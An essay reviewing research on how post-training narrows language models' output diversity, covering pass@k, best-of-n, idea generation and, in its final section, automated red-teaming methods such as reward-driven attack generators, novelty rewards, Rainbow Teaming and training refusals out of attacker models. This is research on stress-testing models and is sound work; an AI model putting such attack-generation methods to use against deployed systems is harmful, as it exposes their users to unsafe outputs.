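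Narrowing can lower the average pass@k across a set of problems. If a model settles on one approach to each problem, its chance p of success on a single sample is near 1 where the approach works and near 0 where it fails. Because pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, a concave function of p, moving success rates towards these extremes lowers the average pass@k if the average p stays the same. Post-training usually raises the average p as well, which tends to increase pass@k, so the overall result can be a gain or a loss.

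In a hypothetical benchmark, each sample from model A has a 30% chance of being correct on 80% of the problems and a 2% chance on the rest. For model B, which has been post-trained, those chances are 95% and 0.1%.

| Samples per problem | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.4% | 76.0% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 80.1% |
| 9 | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| 64 | 94.5% | 81.2% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 84.5% |

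Model B is the better choice for anyone who draws fewer than ten samples, but it would need about 5,200 samples to match model A's result at 256.

### Why voting and best-of-n gain less

Majority voting can't make use of model A's rare successes, because as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. On the hard problems, model A is right 2% of the time, so the right answer wins only if every wrong answer is even rarer. Voting would usually fail on these problems with either model. On the easier problems, where model A is right 30% of the time, voting succeeds as long as no wrong answer is more common.

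Best-of-n can find rare successes, but only if its scorer recognises them. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and a share f of the wrong ones, and the pipeline picks at random from the accepted solutions. The chance that an accepted solution is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 256 samples per problem from the same two models.

| Wrong solutions accepted | Model A | Model B |
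| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9% | 84.5% |
| 1% | 91.6% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 80.2% |

If the checker has a 5% error rate, model A goes from leading by 15 points to trailing by three. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because it would produce more wrong solutions that pass the checker as well as more correct ones.

Scorers that give a number instead of a verdict can be worse, because best-of-n picks the highest score and so tends to pick answers the scorer overrates. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain that a reward model has to score text unlike anything in its training data, and that small changes of wording can shift its scores substantially. More varied samples may therefore give the reward model more chances to make a mistake.

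### The crossover in real models

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a crossover by comparing models before and after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and on mathematics with images. Most of the mathematics runs started from base models. The programming runs started from models that had already had other post-training, so they isolate the effect of RLVR.

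They drew 128 samples per problem on the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest. With n samples, c of them correct, they estimated pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so this is the chance that k samples picked from the n include a correct one.

The RLVR models led at k = 1, and the starting models caught up at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. After RLVR it solved 19, all of them among the 23. RLVR increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved, as in model B.

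One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced over 80% of the gain at one sample but only about 15% of the decline at 256 samples. Developers who want a model for search might therefore benefit from stopping training early.

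When Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR training algorithms at k = 256, three of the six trained models scored slightly above the base model on the held-out problems, and all six did so on the easier benchmark MATH500. These results are less uniform than their statement that base models consistently overtake RLVR models on every benchmark. With training of moderate length, the loss at 256 samples was small or absent.

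In the same study, raising an RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but its pass@k was still lower than the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which should keep a model closer to its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

Post-training can also widen the range of problems that a model can solve. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k after supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, which included methods that the base model rarely or never used.

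### Lucky guesses

Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces guesses that happen to be right. If so, a base model's pass@k at large k partly measures luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of the six problems that they could judge. The same crossover appeared in the programming results, which are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the base model's lead on AIME, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

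These benchmarks also come with an answer key, which someone with a new problem doesn't have. A pipeline can get close to pass@k when it writes programs that can be tested thoroughly or proofs that a computer can check. When the answer is just a number that the pipeline can't check, it has to vote among its samples or rely on a scorer.

### Problems that give no training signal

RLVR has a built-in reason to neglect hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with others from the same group, so a group in which every answer fails has no better answer to reinforce. The chance that a group of G answers contains both successes and failures is

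1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

In a group of eight samples, the chance that a solution appears at least once is 94% if its probability per sample is p = 0.3, 15% if p = 0.02 and 0.8% if p = 0.001. Training therefore mostly strengthens solutions the model already finds fairly often, and rare ones can disappear as the model changes.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to fix this with three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these, then ran GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points,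 with changes on individual tests ranging from −18 to +24.

The teacher's solutions add outside information, so the gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and only 15% of MATH500, far below what such models normally score. The test set-up may have cut off its long answers or rejected their format, so some of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limits.

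Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on synthetic tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models had mastered every skill separately but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of skills, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

Longer reinforcement learning has also given conflicting results. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which long, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems a model could solve, whereas longer training narrowed that range in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. Qu cites another experiment in which reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints raised pass@k even at large k, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the output. Whether RLVR narrows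 coverage seems to depend on the starting model, the choice of problems and the length of training.

### What reinforcement learning changes inside an answer

Some of the gain from RLVR comes from formatting and has little to do with solving problems. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They found that RLVR mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the marks around a final answer.

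They then strengthened those features in the starting model without training it. Under a grader that required the right format, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RLVR model. Accuracy changed much less under a grader that ignored format. A search pipeline could recover part of such a gain by using a more tolerant program to read answers. In another test, Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that a related model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. A further 2,000 training steps improved more than format, raising the main model's accuracy under the grader that ignored format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

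Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether a model can have RLVR's accuracy without its narrowing. They built a hybrid of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and its RLVR version. The hybrid used the RLVR model's token where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The table shows the share of 120 AIME problems that each model solved at least once.

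| Samples per problem | Base | After RLVR | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The hybrid was nearly as accurate as the RLVR model with one sample and solved about 6 percentage points more problems with 256. The 95% interval for that lead runs from 0.8 to 11.0 points, and the hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance. The hybrid also has to run both models for every token, which adds to the compute needed for search. Still, the result suggests that gains in accuracy don't have to come with narrowing, which supports attempts to preserve diversity during training.

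Simpler imitations of the RLVR model worked less well. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RLVR model does, recovered 35% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Making it write "Wait" at certain fixed types of places cut its accuracy by more than half. The RLVR model had learned where to stop and check, which a simple rule couldn't copy.

When both models generated the same number of samples, the base model caught up with the RLVR model only at 256. But the RLVR model's answers were twice as long, averaging about 6,500 tokens compared with 3,250. Generating 128 base answers therefore took about as many tokens as 64 RLVR answers, and solved about the same share of problems. With twice as many tokens for each model, the base model led by 4.5 points. Comparisons at equal numbers of samples can therefore overstate the advantage of models that reason at length.

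Narrowing hardly affected voting here. A vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 16.7% and the RLVR model's from 19.3% to 25.8%, almost the same gain. RLVR cut the number of different openings per 16 answers from 15.6 to 3.2, but the number of different final answers, which is what affects a vote, fell only from 9.4 to 8.0. In the Olmo 3 results, by contrast, the narrower model gained less from voting than one of equal accuracy.

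### Searching over plans

If a model keeps returning to one idea, a pipeline can make it choose among ideas before it writes an answer. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, built a method for this called PlanSearch:

1. The model writes three to six observations about a programming problem.
2. A program forms every combination of up to two observations, and the model derives further observations from each combination.
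3. The model writes a plan from each resulting combination, then a second plan on the assumption that the first is wrong.
4. The model turns each plan into pseudocode and then into Python.

This gives 300 to 400 programs per problem. The table shows the share of recent competition problems solved with models that were current in 2024.

| Model | 1 ordinary sample | 200 ordinary samples | 200 samples with PlanSearch |
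| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 77.0% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained less than GPT-4o from repeated sampling but reached the highest score of the first four models with PlanSearch, so it could carry out many ideas that it rarely chose by itself. PlanSearch added almost nothing for o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, but repeated sampling alone still raised its score by 21 points despite its extensive training.

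In another test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems and 25 programs from each sketch. Once the sketch was fixed, the success rate moved towards either 0% or 100%, so sampling 25 programs from a bad sketch helps little more than sampling one.

The PlanSearch paper measured diversity as the share of program pairs that a model judged to use different ideas. This measure correlated strongly with the relative gain in score from one sample to 200. Part of that correlation may come from how the gain is calculated, because a low score at one sample makes the relative gain larger. PlanSearch sometimes lowers that score by spreading its attempts over more ideas.

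The study also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In many, but not all, pairs, the base model matched or overtook the tuned one as the number of samples grew. Most competition problems come with a few example tests. When the pipeline first discarded every program that failed them, most base models beat their tuned versions even with a single submission. This is good evidence for using base models in best-of-n, because example tests are easy to run and don't reveal the final answer. It doesn't establish that today's base models would similarly beat today's reasoning models.

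### Tree and evolutionary search

In tree search, the effect of repeated steps compounds at each level. If a model proposes five next steps at each of three levels and all of them differ, the tree has 125 endpoints. If each set of five contains only two different steps, it has eight. Merging duplicates at each level cuts the number of steps the model must write from 155 to 35, but the tree still has only eight endpoints. If the right first step never appears, searching below the others can't recover it. Asking for five different steps in one list, as PlanSearch does with observations, is therefore safer than asking for one step five times.

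Evolutionary search, which Google DeepMind used in its coding system AlphaEvolve (2025), changes the prompt as it goes. The pipeline keeps a pool of scored programs and prompts the model with some of them to write an improved one. It adds the new program to the pool if it scores well enough. Suppose a solution needs three changes, each of which the model makes 1% of the time. All three would appear together in about one sample in a million. If the scorer rewards each change separately, in any order, and the search keeps each one it finds, the search needs about 180 samples on average.

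The formula for pass@k no longer applies, because p rises as the pool improves. A scorer that gives credit for partial progress can then matter much more than the variety of a single model's answers. Selection can also narrow the pool, because the descendants of one good program soon fill it if the pipeline always picks the highest-scoring programs. Engineers can counter this by keeping separate pools or reserving places for unusual programs. None of this helps if the model makes the same change to every program it is given, and nobody seems to have measured whether aligned models do this more than base models.

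### Mathematics at the frontier

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented an AI system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout.

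A month later, OpenAI published results from a much broader run. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372, about 9%.

These systems have presumably had extensive post-training, like other frontier models, so post-training clearly doesn't prevent productive search. The two runs support this in different ways. The run with one prompt per problem is close to a test of pass@1, where post-training helps most. The run with 10,000 agents used an enormous budget on one problem, but the agents presumably worked on different parts of it and used each other's results. This would give them varied prompts even if they all answered any given prompt similarly.

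Neither run included a more varied model for comparison. Narrowing could have made the fluid-motion proof more expensive, or kept the second run from solving some of the roughly 3,600 problems on which it made no progress.

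## Whether aligned models run out of new ideas

People who generate ideas with a model usually read through a batch and keep the one or two they like best. A loss of diversity could make a model's ideas more alike, make the best idea in a batch worse, or lead different people to similar ideas because they use similar models. There is strong evidence that a model's ideas resemble one another and some evidence that different users' ideas converge, but the quality of the best idea often declines little.

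### What repetition costs

Suppose that a model, when asked for a birthday present idea, suggests a mug 40% of the time, a book 30% and a plant 20%, while a hundred rarer presents share the other 10% equally. The first 20 samples would contain about five different presents, and the next 20 would add about two more. The duplicate rate, the share of ideas that match an earlier one, would be about 75% in the first batch and 90% in the second. The rate rises as ideas accumulate, so it can only be compared between batches of the same size.

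Duplicate ideas rarely match word for word, so researchers compare their embeddings. They usually compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. An idea counts as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8.

Repetition does less damage to the best idea than to the number of ideas. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, explain that new product development depends on the best idea, which improves with the number of ideas, their average quality and the spread in their quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best idea should exceed the average by this much:

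| Different ideas in the batch | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best idea, in standard deviations above average | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, a model whose 4,000 ideas include only 200 different ones has a best idea about 0.9 standard deviations worse than if all 4,000 were different. If post-training also raised average quality by that much, the best idea would be just as good. The loss would be larger if the missing ideas were mostly unusual, high-quality ones, or if outstanding ideas are more common than a bell curve predicts. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise the best idea.

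### Counting duplicates among research ideas

The best-known duplicate count comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language modelling. Each prompt included ten related papers, the titles of all earlier ideas, and an instruction not to repeat them. Only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were not duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.8. These non-duplicates appeared less and less often until their total levelled off.

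The true number of different ideas may be well above 200, because when each idea is compared with thousands of others, even a low error rate can reject many new ones. If the rule wrongly matched one pair of different ideas in a thousand, independently for each pair, it would reject 63% of new ideas once the pool held 1,000 earlier ones. But the researchers chose the threshold after inspecting sample pairs, so heavy repetition is still likely.

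Despite the repetition, experts rated the model's top-ranked ideas as more novel than human ideas. Forty-nine researchers wrote one idea each, and 79 reviewers scored human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The model's ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8, but their overall scores were about the same. The human ideas were probably not the writers' best, since on average the writers placed them only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

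The ratings also predicted results poorly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, spending over 100 hours on each. Reviewers then scored the finished projects, and the human ideas did better than the model's on many measures. This result does not link the model's lower scores to a lack of variety.

Choosing among the ideas was also difficult. In the 2024 study, the best model judge could tell highly rated ideas from poorly rated ones 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time on a similar test. With selection this unreliable, a more varied batch might not have led to a better final choice.

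### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition in models' answers to open-ended queries. They collected 26,070 queries from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for their main tests. They sampled 50 answers to each of the 100 from each of more than 70 models, and analysed 25 of the models in detail.

The average similarity between a model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of model-query pairs. Random pairs of answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Among the 1,250 answers to each query, the 50 most similar came from about eight different models on average.

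Jiang and colleagues also collected ratings from 25 people for each of several hundred answers. Scores from reward models and model judges matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. A pipeline that uses these scores to choose among equally good ideas may therefore narrow the batch further by consistently favouring one kind.

The similarity scores exaggerate the repetition, however. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found that pairs with different ideas for the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did.

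| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |

The first row is for min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues' ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. Ordinary pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some real repetition remains.

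Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When a language model labelled the images in Jiang and colleagues' data, 90% of the answers used a river and only 3% used weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the models did converge heavily on one image, which some base models also favour. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team collected a usable set of human answers, so nobody knows how much more varied those would have been.

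The count of eight models is equally hard to interpret. The count would be one if the models were completely distinct and about 22 if they were interchangeable, so the models' answers overlapped but were far from interchangeable.

Mixing models should therefore add some variety, but variety should grow more slowly than the number of models. Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling product ideas from several vendors made the set more diverse. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of prompts meant to free models from obvious ideas, reports that the prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still drew on a shared range of ideas. An engineer should measure how many new ideas each extra model adds before paying for it.

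### Comparisons with people

Terwiesch and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a less varied batch can have better top ideas. They compared GPT-4's ideas for products costing under $50 for college students with ideas people produced for a design course. Potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The model's ideas were seven times as likely as the human ideas to rank in the top 10%. When a model rewrote the human ideas in its own style, their ratings did not change meaningfully, so more persuasive wording does not explain the gap.

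As a set, though, the model's ideas were less varied than the human ones. Newer models produced more varied ideas, but still less varied than people's. Purchase intent may also be higher for familiar products, which would make it a weak test of radical ideas.

Larger batches helped more here than in the research study. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of model ideas from 100 to 1,000, coverage kept rising and almost reached the human level, although the model rarely produced ideas in some areas that people had explored. The newer models, the broader task and the different measure of repetition could each explain why coverage did not level off.

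People also have an advantage in these comparisons because each person brings different knowledge, while every call to a model starts from the same weights. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ideas from separate model sessions varied less than ideas from separate people, but combining two prompting strategies reversed this. By contrast, in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), every set of simulated writers was more alike than every human group. Raising the temperature helped only up to a point and made the text less fluent.

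Models' research ideas may fall into only a few types even when their topics differ. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works behind each. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. A language model then sorted the human and model ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed.

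Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of its ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Across seven kinds of gap, the human ideas were as varied as if they were split evenly among 6.1 kinds, compared with 2.9 to 4.4 for the models' ideas.

Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which encouraged the models to connect the supplied papers by asking them to find gaps across them. The human ideas also came from thousands of research teams and had survived experiments and peer review. The result is therefore good evidence that a single model is a poor substitute for a research community, but weaker evidence that it has fewer ideas than a single researcher.

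### Agents that test their own ideas

Research agents get feedback on which of their ideas work, while brainstorming models normally do not. These agents have produced some of the strongest results despite a narrow range of ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on reducing faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. Each agent proposed a training method, received a benchmark score, shared the result with its team and tried again.

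For seven of the ten faults, 28 experienced researchers supplied 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers had about four ideas per fault and could not revise them after seeing results. Even if human and agent ideas had followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also warn against treating the two results as directly comparable.

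They also measured how varied the agents' ideas were. For each fault, they sorted the methods into seven to ten families and calculated the entropy of the mix throughout the run. The entropy stayed at about half its maximum and fell slightly while the scores kept rising. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, when variety was slightly higher, but early improvements are usually the easiest to find anyway.

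Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tried two ways of increasing variety:

- **Different starting points.** On jailbreaks, they gave each agent in a team a different human idea. The teams began with the equivalent of 3.7 equally common families of method, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one human idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and later in the run every kind of team was down to about 1.3. The extra variety did not improve the scores.
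- **A novelty filter.** On two faults, a model judge rejected unsurprising proposals before the agents could test them. The winning methods became much more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate simulated audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result for variety. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. Without assigned directions, the agents quickly converged on a few approaches, such as self-training. When each agent started from a different direction, the team kept exploring, improved faster and reached a higher final score. The jailbreak result is less likely to be due to chance, because that experiment repeated each condition seven times, while this one used one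 team per condition. Variety may also matter more on some problems than others.

In both experiments, the agents could repair a promising idea after it failed and build on one another's results. This makes repetition less wasteful for them than for a person reading a hundred similar product ideas, because the tenth version of an agent's approach may work much better than the first.

### Do users converge, and is tuning to blame?

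Nearly all of these studies compare aligned models with people or with one another. They show that the models' ideas are alike, but they can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training rather than the base model.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closer to isolating the effect of tuning. They had 38 writers produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from both models, which supplied about a third of the text. Padmakumar and He then had another model summarise each essay's main points.

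| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average overlap between two essays' main points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Only InstructGPT made different writers' essays significantly more alike. The extra similarity came from the model's contributions, while the writers' own text stayed as varied. Overlap was only 8% higher than when people wrote alone. This version of InstructGPT was also built on a newer base model, so feedback tuning was not the only difference between the two models. Even so, this is better evidence about tuning than the larger studies provide, because it includes a base model that people used in the same way.

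Convergence between users also depends on what they ask the model to do. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, AI polishing pushed people's explanations towards a common style but left their ideas varied. Writers who ask for help wording their own ideas therefore add less to convergence than those who ask the model for ideas.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) also compared aligned models with base or instruction-tuned versions in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*. They used ten open models to simulate groups of people who matched words with colours or judged which animals or politicians were most alike. The aligned versions mostly produced groups that were less varied or about equally varied, although some aligned Gemma models produced more varied groups when the researchers changed the temperature. None of the models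 matched the variety of real people on the colour task. These tasks measure differences in how people understand concepts, so they are only indirect evidence about brainstorming.

Neither study tested whether tuning makes the best idea worse. To test that, people would have to rate the best ideas from large batches generated by a base model and its aligned version. The closest result is the small poetry contest by West and Potts, in which readers found the base model's poems the most original but never the most pleasant.

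## Whether automated red-teaming misses failures for lack of variety

Red-teaming needs more variety than brainstorming, where one good idea can be enough, because testers want to find as many of a model's weaknesses as possible. In automated red-teaming, this variety has to come from the generator, the model that writes the tests. Experiments show that generators rewarded only for making the target model fail end up writing a very narrow range of tests. The evidence mostly suggests that this reward, rather than alignment, causes the narrowing, but no published experiment seems to have compared base and aligned generators directly.

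### Success rate and coverage

Suppose two generators each write 2,000 tests for a target that has 25 types of failure:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful tests | 1,000 | 200 |
| Success rate | 50% | 10% |
| Types of failure found | 3 | 20 |
| Coverage | 12% | 80% |

Generator A's success rate is five times generator B's, but developers who fixed everything generator A found would leave 22 types of failure in place, compared with five if they used generator B.

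In practice, nobody knows that there are 25 types. A standard way to estimate the chance that the next success will be of a new type is to take the share of successes so far whose type has appeared only once. For generator A that share is probably zero, so the search looks finished after three types, but the estimate covers only failures that this generator can find.

Some researchers therefore count each type of failure once, however many tests trigger it, as *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) does for ordinary software. In real tests, an agent's success rate can also be a poor measure of its variety. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), an agent running on Gemini Flash-Lite fully compromised a test system in 85% of its runs but never exploited one kind of weakness, credential reuse. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini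 succeeded in 56% of its runs but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Some of those paths may differ only in minor steps.

### Repeating and refusing

Alignment can make a generator repeat itself, as in other pipelines, and can also make it refuse to write the tests at all, because post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A generator that refuses 60% of requests at random needs only two and a half times as many calls to produce the same number of tests. But if it refuses every request on some subject, that subject goes untested, even if the other tests are very varied.

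The size of the refusal problem depends on the model. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that aligned reasoning models often recognised the task as adversarial and censored themselves. Before reinforcement learning, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B achieved none of the objectives against GPT-4.1 in one benchmark and 0.5% in another. Afterwards it achieved 79% and 71%.

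They conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not enough. Their own results cast some doubt on "necessary", because refusals apparently were not what limited Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The untrained model succeeded on 23.3% of the first benchmark's objectives with single messages, while a version of Qwen2.5-14B without refusals succeeded on 22.5%.

A low success rate therefore doesn't show which problem a generator has. An engineer has to count refusals separately and measure variety only among the remaining tests.

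### A base model that narrowed

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, established the set-up in which a generator writes test questions, a target model answers them, and a classifier detects failures. Their generator was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model, and their target was the same model prompted to act as a chatbot. They sampled half a million questions from a simple prompt, and 3.7% (about 18,000) drew offensive replies.

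They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With the weakest of three penalties, over 40% of its questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those written by paid human testers.

Of the 100 phrases in the varied tests most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human testers' data. Perez and colleagues warn that the generator's biases still limit which subjects it covers.

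### Rewarding novelty

A weak KL penalty lets the generator settle on one successful test, while a strong one keeps it close to a model that is bad at finding failures. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for tests unlike those the generator had already written:

reward = harmfulness of the reply − β × KL divergence + entropy bonus − λ₁ × word overlap with past tests − λ₂ × similarity in meaning to past tests

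The entropy bonus rewards randomness, but a generator can be random and still cycle through a few old tests. The last two terms lower the reward for each kind of test as similar ones accumulate, so the generator has to try different kinds. In the paper's experiments, neither changing the KL weight nor raising the temperature matched this method on both success and variety.

Their generator was the small base model GPT-2, whose prompts again became less varied when they rewarded success alone. With the novelty rewards, it found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 Chat, a model with a reported toxicity rate of 0% on an earlier set of prompts. That number may be too high. The four replies printed in the main text are polite and confused rather than hateful, yet the classifier gave one a 94% probability of being toxic. A novelty reward also favors prompts that trigger new classifier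 mistakes.

### Keeping an archive

Instead of rewarding novelty, a pipeline can list the kinds of test it wants and fill each place on the list. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid of ten risk categories by ten styles of attack, with one test in each of its 100 cells. Each round has four steps:

1. A program picks a stored test at random, and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose tests work badly.
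2. A model rewrites the stored test to fit the new cell.
3. If the new test differs enough from the old one, the target answers it.
4. A model judge compares the reply with the one drawn by the cell's current test, and the program keeps the more effective test.

This is a quality-diversity search, because tests compete only with others in the same cell. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the tests in the grid worked against two Llama chat models, and 98% against two other models. An instruction-tuned Llama 2 rewrote the tests, so an aligned generator reached nearly every cell. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that choosing the cell first offsets the generator's biases, which might otherwise leave whole categories poorly covered.

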